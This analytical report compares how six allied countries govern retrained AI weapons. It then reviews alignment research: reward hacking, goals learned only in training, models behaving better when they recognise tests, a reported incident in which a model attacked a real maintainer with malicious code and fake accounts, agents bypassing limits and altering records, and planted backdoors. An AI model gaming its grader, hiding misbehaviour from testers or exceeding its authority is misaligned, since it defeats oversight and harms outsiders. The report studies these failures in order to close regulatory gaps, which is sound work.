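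| Country | Class | What a human must decide | Who must approve the weapon | Tests and evidence | What a monthly update reopens | Who can waive what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Autonomous | Use of force, with "appropriate" judgment (binding) | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding (binding) | Realistic tests and legal reviews (binding) | Testing (binding); senior review if the change is substantial (binding) | Deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews |
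| Britain | No separate class | Whatever involvement suits the context, such as limits set in advance (binding) | The Army, a committee, a senior civil servant or ministers, depending on the risk rating (binding) | Performance targets met across the operating envelope; legal review (binding) | Tests of old and new behaviour (binding); risk assessment if the change is material (binding) | The team can "tailor" requirements; named approver not found |
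| Australia | No separate class | How people and the system share control, with no minimum (binding) | Accountable Officer must accept the risks (binding) | Controls in proportion to risk, including testing; legal review (binding) | Legal review if the weapon is "materially modified" (binding); fixed retest not found | Not found |
| Canada | Not found | Unclear, but a human must stay "in the loop" (advisory) | Not found | Legal review (binding); test standard not found | Not found | Not found |
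| France | Partially autonomous | Targets, area, time and rules of engagement (advisory) | Not found | Legal review (binding); qualification of critical functions (advisory) | Complete review if the weapon gains autonomy in decisions (advisory) | Not found |
| Japan | Probably outside the forbidden class | Enough for "appropriate" judgment and a responsible chain of command (binding) | Ministry panel before the project starts (binding) | Seven technical requirements without minimum scores; legal review (binding) | Not found, because the guideline ends with development | Not found |

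Canada's promise is the only one in the table that might forbid the munition as designed, if being in the "loop" means approving each vehicle. Even then, it is unclear who would have to refuse the purchase.

Monthly retraining doesn't make the munition one of the weapons France has renounced, because engineers retrain it between missions and the operator still sets the target class. It would become one if it retrained itself in flight and added lorries to its targets.

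Japan's row assumes that the ministry develops the munition itself. If it bought the munition ready-made, only the legal review would remain.

The British directive sets no separate procedure for autonomous weapons, but the munition clearly falls under British policy on them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires context-appropriate human involvement in "weapons which identify, select and attack targets". It doesn't rule out AI in weapons, but it warns that some ideas may be impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

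Urgent purchases are a likely occasion for a waiver, but Britain may not have settled its rules for them when the ministry wrote its directive. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include a question about how the process for urgent requirements might need to change for AI. Canada has no public waiver procedure, which is unsurprising because it has few requirements to waive.

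### What the monthly update reopens

Monthly retraining fits badly with an approval system designed for weapons that change little for years. In the United States, each new version needs "appropriate" testing, but it needs another senior review only if it differs so substantially that it falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

The approval's scope therefore depends on how the officials worded it. A later version of the recogniser might need their signatures again if they approved one version, but probably wouldn't if they approved a recogniser that engineers retrain every month by a stated procedure. Adding lorries to the target classes would be harder to fit under the old approval, because it changes the intended targets. The directive also requires a legal review of any intended "modification" to a weapon, but doesn't specify whether retraining counts as one.

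The British rules suit frequent updates better. According to Burges Salmon, the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners treats assurance as a cycle in which staff keep reviewing the risks. The directive also requires tests of old behaviours after every update. In Australia, much depends on whether a retrained recogniser makes the munition "materially modified". An army could reasonably say no in most months, but that answer would be hard to defend if the new version had started to confuse ambulances with armoured vehicles, which the army would only know if it had tested for it.

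Testing every monthly update thoroughly would be expensive. At 300 trials for each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 per cent, twelve updates would take 3,600 trials a year. If the updates' true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, an army that demanded a perfect score would also hold back about three good updates a year.

Checking only what has changed since last month takes less work, but small changes can add up to a large one that this check misses. If each monthly update alters the recogniser's labels on 2 per cent of a fixed set of test pictures, then after a year up to 24 per cent of the labels could differ from those of the version that the senior officials approved. Testers could detect this by also comparing each version with the approved one. None of the six countries appears to have a public rule that requires this comparison.

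### Approving a weapon and managing its software

The strictest US duties apply when a weapon enters formal development and again when it is fielded, while the British duties apply to the AI from the first idea until disposal, whatever equipment contains it. If the army moved the recogniser from the munition to a program that only recommends targets, the US senior reviews would no longer apply, but most of the British duties would still apply.

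The American approach is probably stronger for the first version of the munition, because outsiders know which offices must approve it and what they must verify. The British approval level depends on a risk rating whose criteria aren't public. The British approach looks better as written for the twentieth version, because the team must keep checking the risks and someone in the operational organisation must take responsibility for them. But that approach depends heavily on having enough qualified staff, which the ministry's own organisations say they lack. US testing duties also continue after fielding, but the Pentagon's test office has lost much of its staff.

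NATO's principles apply to every version of the munition, but only as shared aims. The task "find armoured vehicles in daylight" might satisfy the principle that AI should have well-defined use cases. The principle that people must be able to act on unintended behaviour is harder to satisfy once jamming has cut the link. A member could still field the munition if it decided that this principle was satisfied.

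### What each phrase would forbid

Three phrases dominate the debate about human control: "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the United States, "context-appropriate human involvement" in Britain, and "meaningful human control" in much of the campaign for a treaty. Tan complains that people use such terms interchangeably, although some concern what a weapon can do and others concern how a military chooses to use it. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings".

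They are easier to tell apart in three situations:

- Watched desert: the box is empty desert, the radio link works, and the operator sees each target on video before the munition dives.
- Jammed desert: the box is the same, but jamming has cut the link and the video.
- Jammed town: the link is cut, and the box covers a town full of traffic.

All three phrases would probably allow the attack in the watched desert. The same weapon is far more dangerous to civilians in the town, because it passes more of their vehicles. Suppose its target-recognition software mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. If the munition passes five civilian vehicles in the desert, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.5 per cent. If it passes 1,000 in the town, the chance is about 63 per cent, assuming the errors are independent and it doesn't find a real target first.

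The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies mainly to a weapon's design. It would forbid a munition that gave the operator no way to set limits or understand what it would attack. But this munition lets the operator choose the area, time and target class, so its design could meet the requirement even if a commander sent it to the town. The attack on the town would more clearly breach the commander's separate duties to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Using the munition in the jammed desert would probably be acceptable, provided the commander knew what was there and how well the recogniser worked.

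The British standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", would probably also allow the weapon to be used under jamming in the desert but not in a town, because limits that are adequate in the desert can be inadequate in a town. The standard also covers the AI's whole life, so the army would probably breach it before launching any munitions if a computer retrained the recogniser and installed each new version without anyone checking it. The American phrase concerns the use of force, so it wouldn't forbid this on its own, but the US testing rules would.

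The effect of "meaningful human control" depends most on who interprets it. On a strict reading, the operator must be able to stop each attack, so the phrase would forbid the munition in the jammed desert as well as in the town. Britain also uses the phrase but holds that context-appropriate involvement is how to achieve it, and on that reading the phrase forbids nothing extra. According to The Cove, 42 states supported meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. The number of supporters is less informative than it seems if some of them would allow the munition in the jammed desert and others wouldn't.

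None of the phrases settles what happens when a tank crew tries to surrender. The recogniser identifies only the vehicle, so it would still classify a tank flying a white flag as a tank. A person watching the video could call off the attack if they had a few seconds and a clear picture, but with the link cut, only the software could do so. According to The Cove, Australian researchers proposed a minimum standard in 2018 under which autonomous weapons would have to learn to avoid protected objects and people who signal surrender. The munition's operator cannot tell it to avoid them, because "armoured vehicles" is the only instruction the recogniser can follow.

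### When one ally supplies the model and another fires

Suppose an American company makes the recogniser and a British crew launches the munition. The US directive requires international transfers to go through existing checks on technology security and foreign disclosure. It doesn't require the buyer to adopt the American standard of human judgment, though the terms of a sale could.

An American approval wouldn't replace Britain's own legal review or its policy check on foreign AI. Both need evidence about the recogniser's mistakes, which the company or the Pentagon may want to keep secret.

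The monthly updates make this harder. Suppose the company releases a version on 1 June, American units install it on 5 June, and the British finish testing it on 25 June. For most of the month the two armies would be using different recognisers in the same battle, and the next version would arrive on 1 July. If the British installed each version immediately, they would be relying on American tests, which may have used different cameras and terrain. President Trump's June memorandum is meant to prevent suppliers from materially changing a model without the US government's approval. An ally that buys the same model would have to get that protection in its own contract.

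The Cove proposes a flag for suspect recommendations, which would cover any from a model that came from a partner or was recently updated. The flag would therefore appear on every attack with this munition. It would be accurate, but crews would probably learn to ignore a warning that is always on.

Responsibility can also be split the other way. A Canadian headquarters might choose the box and the target class while an American crew launches the munition. Each could then say that the other was responsible for the strike. Canada's strategy doesn't make clear whether its "human in the loop" promise covers a strike that Canadians plan and another country carries out. The French ethics committee's guideline says that only the chain of command may change a weapon's targets during a mission. A coalition would struggle to follow it unless the allies had agreed beforehand whose chain of command that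 was.

The Cove's draft script for legal officers includes the question of whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. This makes clear that the Australian commander must follow Australian rules, but it doesn't establish whether this month's recogniser is good enough to comply with them.

The country using the weapon could partly check an updated recogniser by running it on test pictures that it had never shown to the supplier, taken with its own cameras in the places where it expects to fight. A computer can run the update on thousands of stored pictures far faster than a crew can fly 300 trials. British testers could reject an obviously worse update within a day and keep the old version in use while they tested a better one in flight. The contract would have to require continued support for the old version, because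 the crew would otherwise be left with an untested recogniser or none if the supplier supported only its newest version.

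## Failures of learned goals that the rules leave open

An army can use secret test images to check whether an updated recogniser makes more mistakes than the old one. These images are much less useful for detecting alignment failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

Nearly all the recent evidence on these failures comes from large language models, especially agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A vehicle recogniser is far simpler, so the findings may not apply to it. But armed forces are acquiring both kinds of system, and the Pentagon wants its Agent Network project to support decisions all the way to an attack. Suppose a planning agent has to produce a list of twenty verified targets by 6 a.m., and can search databases, send messages and request drone flights.

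### High scores without the intended result

A system exploits a flawed objective when it scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as the drone did by attacking the same burnt-out lorry. If its scoring software only counts how many targets are marked "verified", the planning agent could mark all twenty without looking at any recent pictures.

Language models already do this in programming tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 that had learned from rewards but had received no safety training. In up to a third of runs on some tasks, these versions searched for or read the program that graded them. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request after finding that its grader rewarded even numbers. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR,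 an organisation that tests AI models, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models exploited flaws slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, although the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

The closest rule is in the British directive, which requires evidence that training meets "the intent" of the original requirement. The rule limits the failure only if engineers anticipate the loophole, and an agent may find one they missed.

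The US test manual's measure of "unintended tasks" could detect loopholes later, but the manual excludes reward-trained and generative models, so it does not cover the drone or the agent.

### Goals that matched only in training

A system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Suppose the enemy tanks came from the east in every simulated mission. A drone rewarded for hitting enemy tanks may have learned to hit anything that comes from the east, and it would score just as well. Nobody would notice the error until the drone attacked something else coming from that direction, such as a group of refugees.

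Højmark and colleagues measured a version of this problem by testing whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. Its behaviour can't show which it is following when both favour the same action, so the researchers made them conflict. They used a language model to write fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of o3 on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a programming task.

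| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was very honest when honesty appeared to be rewarded, so it could have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points after researchers trained it to cheat on tests.

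These were unfinished products, and the trend in o3 was weaker on some tasks than others. Still, a planning agent with this tendency would follow a commander's wishes only when it inferred that whoever scored it shared them.

Safety training may help, but its effects don't always carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training the models on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved their scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas was more effective, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blames internet text that portrays AI as evil for earlier cases in which Claude chose blackmail,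 and says newer models no longer do this. An army should therefore give more weight to a supplier's safety results if the tests were quite different from the training.

The requirement in President Trump's June memorandum that AI be "steerable" comes closest to a rule on learned goals. Until there is a test for steerability, the requirement would not catch a failure of learned goals.

For weapons, the Department of Defense requires "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". Realistic trials would detect the drone's wrong goal if some included civilian vehicles coming from the east, but otherwise even a thousand trials would miss it. British guidance has a similar gap. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a training tool for defence staff, describes reliability as consistent performance against defined requirements, and robustness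 as coping with inputs outside the intended design. A drone could perform consistently and cope well with smoke and rain while heading for the wrong vehicles.

### Good behaviour during tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, the testers learn little about how it will behave in use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed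 models did best.

It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Knecht and colleagues added or removed a model's statements that it was being tested, its answers changed very little. Their study covered only reasoning models that anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1 per cent.

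However, a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal numbers of all six models studied. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some scenarios after Anthropic adjusted it internally to make it less inclined to mention being tested.

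*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders during simulated cybersecurity exercises in 100 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 never did. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later models raised it much more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

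The same uncertainty has stopped at least one assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Evaluation awareness could badly mislead a test programme. Suppose a system recognises 95 per cent of test trials as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails 10 per cent of the time otherwise. It would fail in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of test trials, or 1 in 200, so its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure would be 0.995^300, or about 22 per cent. If it could not recognise tests, its chance of doing so would be about 1 in 50 trillion. In the field, it would fail in one mission out of ten.

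Normally, 300 trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Here the true rate is 10 per cent. Running 600 trials would give the testers a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, but they would expect to see only about three. They would probably estimate a failure rate of around 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate.

The result depends heavily on how well the system recognises tests:

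| Share of trials recognised as tests | Chance of passing 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 22% |
| 99% | 74% |

The calculation also assumes that recognition in one trial is independent of recognition in the next. If every trial took place at the same range and the system had a 95 per cent chance of recognising it, the system would have about a 95 per cent chance of passing.

However, the models in *EvalDetectBench* could not easily recognise 95 per cent of tests without also mistaking many real tasks for tests. If a model's ratings of tests and real tasks followed normal curves of equal width, a model with the best score, 0.89, would have to mistake nearly half of real tasks for tests to do so. It would then behave well in those tasks too, and would fail in about 5 per cent of real tasks instead of 10.

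The opposite mistake, taking a real strike for an exercise, is also dangerous because the agent might see no reason to be careful. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs that models believed they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. Armies make this mistake easier because they spend so much time on realistic exercises.

The nearest rule is again the US requirement for "realistic conditions". A strict tester could read it to mean that the system must be unable to tell a trial from a mission. But none of the allied texts appears to require anyone to check this, so testers following them would probably miss the failure before fielding. British staff, who must monitor AI in service, could detect it later if they record what goes wrong.

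### Acting beyond authority

A system acts beyond its authority when it carries out its task by means that nobody authorised. If the planning agent couldn't get a drone flight approved by 6 a.m., for example, it might use an officer's account to approve the flight itself.

In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but this failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Across two exercises and several models, AISI found 19 such cases in 122 attempts, according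 to its incident report as quoted by Willison.

AISI was partly at fault because it had set up the exercise incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and hadn't told the models not to manipulate people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

In a simulation, a clear order did not always stop Mythos 5 from continuing its attack. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

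The order did prevent most of the attacks, and Mythos 5 might have obeyed more reliably if the order had been in its original instructions. With only 25 runs, the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but a commander would find even a rate of 3 per cent alarming.

The model often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it separately, it said an attack would harm a real person. An agent's correct answers about its rules of engagement would therefore be weak evidence that it will follow them. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, sometimes citing the fact that the dates were in 2026. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack seem acceptable.

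Less dramatic cases happen outside attack exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. The company considers the impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it found or how many runs it checked, so nobody outside can work out how common they are. Anthropic evidently didn't think better instructions would be enough. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools were reliable.

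The US weapons directive's rule on time and area is an effective limit on a drone if a separate navigation system enforces the boundary. Britain's aviation regulator similarly wants a conventional program to back up a learned controller. The US directive doesn't apply to the planning agent because the agent isn't a weapon.

NATO's principle on "disengagement or deactivation" does cover the agent. An officer could switch it off after noticing that it had approved its own flight, but by then the drone might already be in the air. Schiff's Senate bill would ban systems from expanding their own limits, which is almost exactly this failure, but the bill is not law and is about weapons.

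### Behaviour that somebody planted

A supplier, an employee or an enemy who has tampered with the training data can also deliberately train a system to have a hidden behaviour that only a particular cue triggers. For example, a recogniser might label every tank correctly except those with a certain marking.

Researchers build harmless versions of such models to study them. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. It added notes about data types to its computer code in tests but not in real use. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal numbers to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but they knew what the hidden behaviour was, and they had access to the model's internals, which a military buyer may not have.

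Højmark and colleagues found evidence that data alone can change a model's conduct. In their coding experiments, they trained each model on roughly 9,200 fake documents that described what graders and other authorities wanted, not how an AI behaved. The documents still shifted even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference. The researchers controlled a whole stage of training, so an enemy who slipped a few documents into a much larger collection would presumably have less influence.

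Ordinary trials are a poor way to find planted behaviour. If the cue that triggers it appears in 1 of every 10,000 pictures, a test with 300 random pictures has only a 3 per cent chance of including the cue. An enemy who knows the cue can show it to the recogniser every time.

The US weapons directive has listed "enemy cyber attacks or infiltration" of industry among the causes of failure since 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists published a summary of it. The US test manual's rule on poisoned data and Britain's requirement to record where data came from limit the risk, mostly by making tampering harder. Testers following these rules would detect planted behaviour only if they guessed the cue that triggers it or found the bad data.

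President Trump's rule against unapproved changes by suppliers would help against tampering after delivery, but not against behaviour already present at delivery. Removing Anthropic's model also doesn't show whether its replacement is free of planted behaviour.

### Where the existing rules are enough

Defenders of the current rules could reply that general duties already cover all of this. The US definition of failure is broad enough to include a wrong goal, and allied texts also require retesting and ways to shut systems down. This is a good reply for a narrow recogniser, because its failures are wrong labels, which testers can count, and an army can withdraw a bad version. Even if the training treated all errors as equally serious, testers can still count mislabelled ambulances separately.

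The general duties offer less protection with a language-model agent. Retesting helps little if the agent recognises the new test as easily as the old one, and a shutdown depends on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic says that in earlier incidents Claude kept to the exercises it had been given and never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so logs would have helped investigators. But Anthropic has also published 2026 case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change, so an army would need logs that the agent can't edit.

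Another reply is that a narrow recogniser is unlikely to know it is being tested. This is almost certainly right, though the reply fails for agents. A program that receives a picture and returns "tank" has no plan that could depend on whether someone is watching. It can still learn to rely on something found only at the test range, such as numbers painted on the targets, and then do worse in war. Testing it on pictures from other places should reveal this. The main exception is planted behaviour, because a recogniser can respond to a hidden cue without understanding anything about tests.

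The best reply is that limits on area, time and authority contain a failure whatever its cause. A drone with enough battery for 40 minutes can't search for two hours, whether its goal is flawed, misunderstood or planted. This holds for recognisers and agents alike, as long as the system can't get around the limit. Physical limits are often possible for a drone. For the planning agent, the "area" consists of networks, accounts and permissions, and Claude's use of link-shortening services shows how easily an agent can find a gap in such limits. Even a perfect limit doesn't prevent mistakes inside it, so the drone could still attack an ambulance in the permitted valley during the permitted time.

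### Wording that would close the gaps

The simplest fix is to delete the US test manual's exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI, even if the new procedures are incomplete at first. Closing the remaining gaps requires new duties, and the following sentences could be used in any of the allied rulebooks.

| Failure | Possible wording | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed objective | Before training, the programme manager must list ways to score well without meeting the commander's need. Before fielding, testers must check for each of them and look for others. | Reward-trained drones and agents |
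| Goal that matched only in training | Before fielding, testers must run trials in which the intended goal and its likeliest substitutes lead to different actions. | Reward-trained drones and agents |
| Better behaviour in tests | Testers must measure how well the system distinguishes trials from real use. The approving official must not rely on trials it can recognise unless monitored use supports the results. | Agents |
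| Acting beyond authority | Before fielding, testers must confirm that controls the system cannot change enforce its limits on targets, area, time, networks and accounts. | Agents, and drones without a radio link |
| Planted behaviour | Before purchase, the supplier must give independent testers the history of the training data and of each change to the model, and access to its internals. | Recognisers and agents |

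Each sentence also needs a consequence if the evidence is missing. The approving official should have to refuse the system, and any waiver should be in writing and have an expiry date. "Must" is the safest verb. Human Rights Watch objected when the 2023 directive replaced "shall" with "will", though a Pentagon official replied that the change only followed the department's style guide.

Some of these duties would be much easier to meet than others. Engineers already know how to block a network connection or confine a drone to a set area. A supplier could document the images used to train a recogniser, but probably not every source of a large language model's training data, so buyers would have to depend more on inspecting the language model's internals.

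The duty on evaluation awareness would be the hardest to meet because, before fielding an agent, an army has no real missions to compare with its trials. It could start by giving the agent low-risk work, such as scheduling supply flights, and comparing its behavior there with its behavior in tests. But an agent that behaves well with supply flights may not behave the same way when it chooses targets, and letting it choose targets to find out would be unsafe.
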